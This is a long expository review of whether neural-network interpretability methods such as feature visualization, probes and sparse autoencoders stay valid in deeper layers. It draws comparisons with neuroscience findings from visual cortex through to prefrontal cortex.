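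The OpenAI group had already claimed less for the pictures than this test requires. In its survey of the early layers, it compared a feature visualization to a variable name in a program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something memorable but doesn't describe everything the variable does. That is a fair defence of using the pictures as names, but it doesn't cover *Zoom In*, where the first argument about curves was that the picture reveals what causes the unit to fire. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using visualizations alongside other methods, and using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

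### How much a maximum can tell

The same paper has a mathematical argument in which a unit is a function f that takes an image x, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and returns an activation. At its best, feature visualization finds the images where f is largest and smallest, along with the values f_max and f_min. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well anyone could predict f(x) for a new image from this information.

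There is one trivial strategy, which is to ignore the pictures and always guess halfway between the two values. That guess is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee anything better if all we know is that f is a neural network. For any strategy and any unit, another possible unit has exactly the same visualization, and the strategy is wrong about that other unit by at least this amount for some image. A second theorem shows that the visualizations can't even guarantee a right answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

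As an illustration, suppose a function of x between 0 and 1 has its minimum, 0, at x = 0 and its maximum, 1, at x = 1. It might rise in a straight line, with a value of 0.9 at x = 0.9, or it might stay close to 0 until just before x = 1 and then rise sharply. The two extremes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which function we have. If we know in advance that the function is a straight line, the two points determine it completely.

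Geirhos and colleagues considered several such assumptions about f, and most of them didn't help. The guarantee holds if f is constant or is linear with a single input, but not if f is piecewise linear, convex or only ever increasing. It doesn't even hold for all linear functions with more than one input. If f is known to change slowly enough, the pictures can also show whether f(x) is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

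The failure for linear functions is surprising because a first-layer unit is linear before its non-linear rule is applied, and visualization is supposed to work there. The failure comes from how the theorem limits the images. If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the best picture turns on every pixel with a positive weight and turns off the rest, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If all images must instead have the same overall strength, as in the first-layer check described earlier, the best picture has the same pattern as the weights and reveals the unit completely.

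The theorem is about how much a researcher knows before making the picture, rather than about depth. It still supports the sceptics' view, because researchers know that a unit near the input is almost linear and what limit to put on the images, but they know neither in the middle of a network. However, the theorem describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce units that behave so awkwardly between their extremes. Researchers can also look at photographs from the whole range of activations, not just two extreme images.

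Newer methods try to describe some of the rest of the function. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a search for images that differ widely but activate a unit to the same degree, to find out which differences don't affect the unit. In a standard ResNet-50, another image classifier, 67% of the searches converged for units in one hidden layer but only 27% in a deeper one. In a version of the network trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input, the figures were 88% and 89%. The drop with depth in the standard network therefore seems to come at least partly from how it was trained.

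### What people learn from the pictures

Experiments with human participants give an idea of how far real units are from the worst case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine reference images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and nine at the opposite extreme, then asked which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations and 92% of the time when they were photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

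This result counts against the sceptics in one way, because accuracy was reasonably high across most layers. People could match the abstract patterns of later layers as well as the stripes and textures of earlier ones. Accuracy was also similar for units that earlier work had picked out as especially clear and for units chosen at random.

But Borowski and colleagues had deliberately made the task as easy as possible by taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 units from nine networks. Participants shown example photographs got about 80% right on every network. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by using test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of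 the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes it less likely that a unit responds to one thing at its peak and something else below it, which would have made the harder task unfair. More likely, people had learned what activates the unit most strongly and not much else. Drawn curves had shown how the curve detectors respond across the rest of their range, but for a deep unit a researcher may have only examples of the peak.

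The nine networks don't support a simple decline with depth either. In most of them, a layer's position told the researchers little about how well people did. In the two CLIP models, later layers did clearly better than early ones. (The study left out the very first convolutional layers, because anyone can read those filters directly, so the comparison begins just after the easiest case.)

Another experiment tested the claim that a visualization isolates the cause of a unit's response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to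 say which copy activated the unit more.

| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

Picking the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, without any information about the unit. A visualization is supposed to separate features such as a dog's eye and the rest of its face, which photographs can't do because the two always occur together. That advantage didn't show up in this test. The square had a fixed size and shape and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, so the test may have missed some real understanding.

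The older task of choosing between two photographs is also easier than it looks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it but replaced the most activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. People should have scored about 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, probably because they could rule out a photograph by seeing what the unit did *not* respond to. The two networks swap places in the ranking when their scores are measured from these baselines instead of from 50%.

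Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a feature's visualization, nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. Then they either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The features came from SAEs trained on the last layer of six vision transformers, and the analysis covers 377 people. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary classifier of the same size. The four general-purpose models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) all did worse than that classifier.

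So people can understand a good deal about highly abstract features in current models, but their confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand them. Participants who described DINOv2's features were the most confident, even though its features came last in the clicking task and people agreed least on how to describe them.

The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features were in one part of the image. This may be one of the conditions that no longer hold deeper in the network. An edge detector in the first layer can only respond to a small patch, so a person always knows where to look, while a deep feature can depend on the whole scene. The study covered only six models and one layer from each, so it can't establish whether this lack of concentration is what makes deep features hard to interpret.

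### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further than the other sceptics and doubt that anyone can understand a large model by working up from its parts. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. In such systems, a huge number of weak interactions produce the behaviour, so understanding one component well does little to explain the whole. On this view, the curve detector was never a good guide to the rest of the network, because it is one of the few parts that work like a simple mechanism.

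They also argue from the size of the models. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind seems unlikely to capture what those weights do. If it could, a far smaller model would presumably have worked as well. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which is where a model is most likely to do something dangerous.

The hand-built curve detector shows that at least some parts of a network have compact explanations, but its trouble with colour and texture is the kind of loss Hendrycks and Hiscott predict. How serious the loss is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying needs an explanation that holds in unusual cases, but it doesn't have to cover everything else the model can do.

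Their third argument is that the field's returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT showed a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers switched to a different set of texts. Another example is a months-long study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Both examples are good evidence that an explanation can fit the test data and fail just outside it. Their account of saliency maps is less fair, because they write as if every kind of map had failed the randomization test.

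Researchers also disagree about the starting assumption that people can understand how a network reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that a model reasons through steps a person could follow. Success with curves cannot settle the disagreement, because people could already explain how to detect a curve before anyone examined the network.

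Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, then uses those patterns to steer the model. This avoids the long chain of labels that starts at the pixels, but the label "honesty" on such a pattern is as hard to check as the label on a truth probe.

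## The view that a method is valid only where its assumptions hold

Some researchers think both camps are wrong to focus on how deep in the network a feature is, because depth matters only if it breaks one of the method's assumptions. On this view, the work on curves shows that the assumptions held for curves, and researchers still have to test whether they hold for dog heads or false statements.

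### When only one answer fits

The central idea is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to establish identifiability before they attach a meaning to a feature.

An autoencoder with no sparsity penalty illustrates the problem. An encoder r turns the activations x into a list of features, a decoder q turns the list back into activations, and training minimizes ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any reversible transformation a, such as a rotation that mixes the features together. Apply its inverse after the encoder and a itself before the decoder. The two cancel:

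‖x − q(a(a⁻¹(r(x))))‖² = ‖x − q(r(x))‖².

If one solution has separate features for speech and music, another that blends the two in each feature scores equally well on the training objective. Anyone who labels a feature "speech" is therefore relying on luck.

The sparsity penalty in an SAE removes many of these alternatives, because mixing features usually makes more of them active at once. But several different sparse solutions can still do about equally well, as Joshi and colleagues point out. (Two dictionaries that differ only in the order or the scale of their directions count as the same answer.)

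The data must also vary in the right ways. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts and provably recovers the concepts that vary. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. This helps explain why edges are easier to isolate than truth, which tends to change along with how probable a statement's wording is.

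### Three levels of claim

Different kinds of claims need different amounts of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme of association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

Labelled prompts and a probe are enough to test a claim of association, such as the claim that certain activations go along with refusal. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

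To test a claim about intervention, the researcher replaces the activations and measures how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This isn't enough to show that the intervention targets the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect. The effect might also disappear on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

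A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, for example that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a jailbreak prompt it had answered harmfully. To test this claim, a researcher has to intervene on that same case and specify what stays fixed while the activations change. The result applies to one run of the model, and extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the network's parts interact.

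Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same network with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. Interpreting the result is harder because the patch may also change how later layers process everything else, in which case the output partly reflects how the researcher made the patch.

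On this scheme, a claim that an SAE's features correspond to a unique set of concepts is counterfactual, while the usual evidence for it (low error and few active directions) is only associational. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure depends on how ordinary verbs are read. They treat "encodes" as possibly counterfactual, but many researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can find the property.

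Depth doesn't appear anywhere in the scheme. A probe at layer 20 gives the same kind of evidence as a probe at layer 1.

### A guarantee for sparse codes

For sparse codes, mathematicians have worked out exactly when there is only one answer. Suppose we already know a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, each of length 1, and want to find which of them make up an activation x. If there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations give x, but there may be only one that uses the fewest directions. This depends on the largest overlap between any two directions, called the mutual coherence:

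μ = the largest value of |dᵢ · dⱼ| for i ≠ j.

A combination of k directions is certain to be the only sparsest one if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

a result reviewed in *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019).

To prove this, suppose x had two different descriptions, each with at most k directions. Subtracting them would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The other directions would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, but there are at most 2k − 1 of them and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (2k − 1)μ would have to be at least 1, which is impossible when k is below the limit.

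Now take 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a size that researchers have also used to test SAEs on synthetic data. So many directions can't all be nearly perpendicular. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives the minimum overlap, known as the Welch bound, for N directions in m dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − m) / (m(N − 1))) = √(3,100 / 319,900) ≈ 0.098.

Even with the directions spread out perfectly, k must therefore be below (1 + 10.16)/2 = 5.58, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active directions. If the directions were random, the largest overlap would typically be about 0.5, and the guarantee would cover only one active direction.

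This guarantee covers the worst case, so a single pair of similar directions lowers the limit for every combination, even those that don't contain the pair. A different condition in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) allows many more active directions. If every set of 100 directions is linearly independent, as random directions practically always are, the sparsest description is unique as long as it has at most 50 active directions. But checking this for a given dictionary means testing an enormous number of sets, and with 50 active directions a little noise could change the answer.

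Learning the dictionary as well is harder, as *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) notes. The data must then contain the directions in enough different combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary from a suitable set of k × C(N, k)² examples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose the k active directions from N. For 3,200 directions with 5 active, that is about 4 × 10³¹ examples.

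Recovery can succeed with much less than the theory requires. Song and colleagues made synthetic data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. The coherence guarantee covers at most 2 active directions here, and the theorem requires 940,800 examples, while they had 50,000. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of directions active and sets the rest to zero, still found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones (1 is perfect). A standard SAE reached only 0.63 on the same data. However, the researchers gave the TopK SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active directions, which nobody knows for a real middle layer.

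Even if a unique answer exists, training may not find it. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that a unique answer is typical for sparse data, even with some noise. For training, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in an extreme case, where almost every activation contains a single feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per activation, but still requires a limit on how many.

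### Which assumptions can we check?

Near the input of GPT-2, we can check what an SAE assumes. In a middle layer, we mostly have to presume it.

| Assumption | Token and position vectors | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions | True by construction | Presumed |
| Few directions are active at once | Exactly two | An SAE gives a count, but the count depends on its settings |
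| Directions overlap little | Anyone can compute every overlap | We can compute overlaps only between the directions the SAE learned |

The token vectors may not meet the coherence condition. With two active directions, every overlap has to be below 1/3, and the vectors for "dog" and "dogs" probably overlap more than that. But near the input we don't need the condition's guarantee of uniqueness, because a computer can check directly that no two of the roughly 51 million token-position pairs give the same sum.

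The guarantee that a sparse code is unique doesn't apply at layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2, where we need it. Bloom's dictionaries for that model had about 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the guarantee covers at most 14 active directions, and the sparse autoencoder at layer 9 used 71. The code might still be unique, since recovery often succeeds beyond the guarantee, but that would need separate evidence. The limit is on the number of active directions rather than on depth, so a deep layer with ten active directions could be within it.

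*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Lee Sharkey and many others, likewise traces several weaknesses of SAEs to their assumptions. SAEs assume that features are linear, but researchers have found some that don't lie along a single direction. They also assume that sparser representations are more interpretable, but a large enough dictionary can give every data point its own direction, which is as sparse as possible and explains nothing. The review leaves open whether superposition is fundamentally true or merely a useful idea. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem also fits this view, because what a feature visualization can guarantee depends on what we already know about the unit.

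### Testing assumptions by their consequences

Sceptics can object that checking the assumptions leaves us with the same problem. To check that activations in a middle layer are sums of a few fixed directions, it seems we would need to know the directions, which are what we were trying to find.

Some assumptions have consequences we can test without knowing the answer. If there is only one right dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs that start from different random values must learn the same directions. If they don't, either the conditions for uniqueness don't hold or training failed to find the right dictionary. Song and colleagues want researchers to report this agreement routinely.

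Results are mixed on whether SAEs learn the same features in different training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, using the settings that gave the most agreement. This similarity score and the 30% figure measure different things. Song and colleagues favour TopK SAEs for consistency, but Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than the older kind with a sparsity penalty.

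Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found the older kind more consistent, although it reconstructed the activations less well. They called a feature unstable if a similar direction appeared in no more than 5% of the other runs. With TopK SAEs of 16,384 directions on GPT-2, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. The share also fell with depth in Gemma-2 2B. The pattern was less regular in Pythia-160M, where the share with the largest dictionary rose from 5% at layer 4 to 47% at layer 7, then fell to 11% at layer 10.

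Agreement doesn't always get worse with depth, and in two of the three models it improves. At layer 7 of GPT-2, many of the unstable features were about spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while the stable ones were more often about phrases or meanings. We would expect the reverse if features close to the input were always the easy ones.

A synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that a method can fail because directions overlap heavily. They built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 well spread out and 20 squeezed into a single plane, and made each activation by adding eight directions. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 crowded directions reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found roughly the same plane. Both results came from the same method and the same data, so depth can't explain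 the difference.

In such a case we can identify the plane but not the directions inside it. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the exact feature. Sorting inputs into two classes needs even less than steering, so a lie detector might work without a unique dictionary.

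Agreement between runs can't prove that the features are real. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, runs agreed with each other less than they agreed with the truth (0.77 against 0.95 when the dictionary was twice as large as necessary), so agreement understated their accuracy. But those data were constructed as sparse sums, as the method assumes. Where that assumption is false, every run can make the same mistake, such as merging two concepts that always occur together in the training text into one feature.

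Comparing different methods, such as SAEs and probes, is a better test because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Joshi and colleagues consider this more tractable than asking whether any method has found the truth. But a correlation, such as the one between truth and probable wording, can still mislead different methods in the same way.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments can help to answer:

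1. Does the way a network encodes features change with depth? Supporters of the methods expect little change and sceptics expect more, while those who focus on assumptions expect the answer to vary between layers and even between features in one layer. Brains offer evidence on this as well as artificial networks.
2. When a probe or an SAE gets a good score, how much of that comes from the network and how much from the method? If a method can score well without finding anything real, its scores at depth count for little on any of the three views.
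3. Can we learn what we need from networks whose inner workings we know because somebody built them in? Such networks supply the missing answers, but sceptics doubt that they resemble natural ones closely enough.
4. Can interventions replace a known answer? Supporters of the methods rely on them heavily. The other two groups want to know what else a change to the activations might have affected.

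## What neuroscience found from sensory to association cortex

Long before anyone tried to interpret an artificial network, neuroscientists took methods that worked on cells a few connections from the eye and used them in areas that deal with objects, decisions and plans. They too had to infer that the methods would still work there. Signals from a monkey's eye reach primary visual cortex (V1) through a relay in the middle of the brain. The path for recognizing objects then runs through areas V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). Beyond these are association areas such as prefrontal cortex, which combine information from the senses with memories and goals.

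The sequence roughly matches the layers of an image network. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* notes that in primates, early layers of the image classifier AlexNet best predict activity in early visual areas and later layers best predict IT. But an area's position in the sequence is only a rough guide to which layers match it. In the tree shrew, a small relative of primates, AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers already best predicted activity in V2.

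### What made V1 easy

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats while showing the cats spots, bars and edges. Many cells had a tuning curve with a clear peak, and fired strongly for a bar at one angle but barely at all for one at right angles to it.

Each cell responds only to a small part of the scene, its receptive field. Modellers later turned the receptive field into a list of weights w, one for each point of the image x, so that the predicted firing rate is

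r = f(w · x),

where f is a simple non-linear rule. A unit in the first layer of an image network follows the same formula. It suits the cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple. Complex cells respond to a bar whether it is lighter or darker than the background, and the usual model gives them two sets of weights, with stripes offset by a quarter of a cycle:

r = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)².

Because of the squares, a light bar and a dark bar have the same effect.

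V1 was a good place for this approach because a bar has only a few properties to vary and the path from the eye is short. Researchers can also estimate a simple cell's weights directly by showing random noise and averaging the images that came just before each spike. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, so the preferred angle mostly changes gradually as an electrode moves sideways through the cortex, and a wrong label would stand out.

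### How much the standard models explained

A tuning curve describes how a cell responds to bars, but animals mostly look at other things. In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), Carandini, Demb and colleagues set a harder test, in which a model has to predict a cell's response to any stimulus, including natural scenes. They reported these results:

| Cells | Stimulus | Variance predicted |
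|---|---|---|
| One retinal cell | Randomly flickering spot of light | 81% |
| V1 | Movies imitating natural vision | About 40% of explainable variance |
| V4 | Four natural images per second | About 10% of explainable variance |

Explainable variance is the part of a cell's response that recurs when the same stimulus is repeated. Brain cells are noisy, so no model could predict the rest.

The fall from 81% to 10% doesn't settle the question of transfer, because the two figures are hard to compare. The stimuli and the measures both differ, and the V4 figure came from unpublished data and a model that ignored the timing of responses. Carandini and colleagues also say the retinal model would quickly get worse if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed. A higher contrast, for example, makes the cell less sensitive and shortens the time over which it adds up light, so the model needs new weights.

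Two studies in their review avoid this difficulty by staying in V1 and changing only the stimulus. In cats, a model with two sets of weights predicted the preferred angle of complex cells to within about 4 degrees. But for most of the cells, it predicted responses to natural images far less accurately than the noise allowed. In monkeys, weights fitted to one class of stimulus, such as striped gratings, predicted responses to that class better than responses to natural scenes. Depth can't explain either failure. Even in V1, where tuning curves work best, an accurate tuning curve can be a poor guide to how a cell responds to a photograph.

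The early ground truth was therefore only partial. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that up to 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. They reasoned that researchers recording with a single electrode tend to find neurons that fire a lot, and so might have missed as many as 60% of V1's neurons. For the rest, models explained 30% to 40% of the variance under natural conditions. Multiplying 40% of the neurons by 30% to 40% of the variance gives 12% to 16% explained.

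The estimate is rough and assumes that researchers knew nothing about the neurons they had missed, but the bias it points to also affects artificial networks. Olshausen argued that researchers had chosen stimuli to fit existing ideas of how neurons should respond, and that even the division into simple and complex cells might be an artefact of how they analysed the data. If researchers study only the units that fit a method, the method will have a good record near the input even if it would fail on the other units there.

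### What deep networks predict now

Deep networks have since replaced hand-made models as the best way to predict how visual neurons respond. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded from 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 while the mice saw tens of thousands of natural images. A four-layer network predicted 73% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for a model with a single set of weights followed by a non-linear rule. Their networks predicted 56% for 166 monkey V1 neurons from an existing dataset. These figures cover only neurons that responded reliably to repeated images, about half of the mouse neurons.

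The networks were also larger than necessary. Two layers predicted responses almost as well as four, and Du and colleagues could fit a separate small model to each neuron without losing accuracy. All the small models share a first layer of 16 filters, mostly striped patches and centre-surround spots. The second layer needed an average of 32 feature maps for a mouse neuron and 7 for a monkey neuron. Researchers now have V1 models that predict well and are small enough to examine piece by piece.

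Neuroscientists can predict responses in V4 and IT, but their models of these areas are complex. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues predicted about half of the explainable variance in both areas using a network they had selected for recognizing objects. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, still describe deep networks as the strongest models of these areas. But they point out that the predictions usually come from fitting a weighted sum of thousands of artificial units to each biological neuron, which risks overfitting and gives little insight into what the neuron does. They add that newer designs have greatly improved computer vision but predict neurons only a little better. Their own model learns one stage at a time, without sending error signals back through the whole network, and predicts V1, V2 and V4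 neurons at least as well as comparable networks.

As in mouse V1, comparisons for IT leave out many recordings because the responses aren't repeatable enough. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 vision models with recordings from two macaques that saw 22,248 photographs of objects. It keeps only the recording sites with fairly repeatable responses, 157 of 320 in one monkey and 141 of 256 in the other. At a typical remaining site, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.71 or 0.83, depending on the monkey.

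A model can predict an IT neuron's responses well without showing what the neuron represents. If the prediction is a weighted sum of 2,000 artificial units, somebody still has to interpret those units, and for deep units that is the original problem. Some researchers instead use the neuron's own responses to find the stimuli that drive it, much as feature visualization does for an artificial unit. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, connected neurons in V1, V4 and the rear part of IT to networks that generate images, and adjusted the images according to how strongly the neurons fired. They did this because describing neurons by their tuning to simple features works in V1 but breaks down in higher areas, where neurons respond to varied and unpredictable features.

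### Cells that mix variables

Many neurons in prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task variables, which is called mixed selectivity. A neuron might fire for a certain picture, but only when the animal is doing one of two tasks and only if the picture came first. For years, many researchers treated such cells as a nuisance and concentrated on the few with clear tuning.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed the mixed cells instead, using data from 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. In one version of the task, the monkeys judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other they picked out the remembered pictures in order. The variables were the first picture, the second picture and the version of the task.

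The researchers then removed each neuron's tuning to one variable. For example, they altered the recorded responses so that each neuron's average was the same for both versions of the task, while its responses to particular combinations still differed. Every neuron's tuning curve for that variable would now be flat, but a decoder could still recover the variable from the whole population.

For example, let a be 1 for the second version of the task and 0 for the first, and let b be 1 for one picture and 0 for another. Neuron B fires when b = 1. Neuron X fires when exactly one of a and b is 1, which is called exclusive or (XOR). In each version of the task, each neuron fires for one picture and not the other, so its average over the two pictures is ½ in both versions. Neither neuron is tuned to the task, but together they reveal which version is being performed, since a = 1 exactly when only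 one of them fires.

A researcher who tested one variable at a time would conclude that both neurons ignore the task. A method from V1 can fail this way in prefrontal cortex because it measures each average correctly but misses the information in the combinations of variables.

A decoder that only adds up the activity of B and X with fixed weights would also fail. Each neuron has the same average activity for both tasks, so any weighted sum also has the same average for both, and no threshold on that sum can separate the tasks in all four cases. To separate them, the decoder has to detect which combination is present.

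### Why mixing helps a simple readout

If neurons that mix variables are so hard to interpret, it may seem odd that the brain has so many. Rigotti and colleagues argue that they make things easier for the neurons that read them. A simple readout neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has to fire when exactly one of a and b is 1, and receives input from two specialized neurons, A = a and B = b. Its weights p and q would have to satisfy four conditions:

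- with neither active, 0 ≤ θ
- with only A active, p > θ
- with only B active, q > θ
- with both active, p + q ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives p + q > 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

Now add a neuron C that fires only when a and b are both 1, so that C = a × b. The readout can use the sum A + B − 2C with a threshold of ½:

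| a | b | A | B | C | A + B − 2C | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The mixing has to be non-linear. A neuron with the response a + b also mixes the two variables, but the readout could get the same signal by adding A and B itself. A and B place the four cases at the corners of a square, and C lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to sort the four cases into "fire" and "don't fire". A readout can produce 14 of them with A and B alone, and all 16 once it also has C.

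Neuroscientists describe this as an increase in dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the population's activity varies. Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixing, but a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the collapse.

Superposition also makes neurons respond to several things, but it fits features into fewer dimensions, whereas non-linear mixing adds dimensions that a readout can use. Researchers may be able to separate superposed responses into simpler features, but a non-linear combination may itself be what the rest of the brain uses. A drawback of non-linear mixing is that lower-dimensional codes tend to generalize better to new situations.

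### Do neurons form groups?

Showing how the code changes across the cortex requires data from more than the prefrontal cortex. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 cortical regions in mice doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. For long stretches of trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

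The researchers described each of 13,733 neurons by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side the patch appeared on, the mouse's choice, the movement of its whiskers and the side where it had reason to expect the patch. They then tested whether the neurons within a region formed distinct groups in this eight-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm always finds groups, so they also ran it on artificial neurons drawn from a single smooth distribution with the same average and correlations as the real ones. They counted a region as grouped only if its real neurons formed clearly tighter clusters than the artificial ones.

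Only three regions passed: primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex and part of primary touch cortex. Clustering generally weakened along the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive regions (a rank correlation of −0.63). The comparison with artificial neurons was essential because the groups that seemed clear in one prefrontal region's sorted data were no tighter than groups in a structureless cloud of points.

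The journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a new title, *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, and covers more than 14,000 neurons. Stefano Fusi, a senior author, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that specialized neurons exist but are exceptions. He also says that neuroscientists spent decades studying one neuron at a time and "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood".

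This is the best evidence from the brain that the code changes with depth, because the task and the analysis were the same in every region. But the evidence is about whether neurons fall into groups, and a group need not correspond to a single variable. Even the groups in primary visual cortex depended on a mixture of variables, including whisker movement and the mouse's choice. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, also note that neurons can mix variables and still fall into categories.

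Small samples may also partly explain the absence of groups. Posani and colleagues had an average of about 320 neurons per region before excluding those that the eight variables hardly affected. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 20,000 neurons from a single frontal area, roughly half of them from earlier recordings. In both sets of recordings, mice used their whiskers to feel where a pole was, waited, and then licked left or right. The researchers sorted 7,340 of the newly recorded neurons into 94 groups by how their firing rose and fell during a trial. Other clustering methods reproduced 59 of these groups, which contained 74% of the neurons. The earlier recordings gave very similar groups. Largely separate populations carried the stimulus, the choice and the movement.

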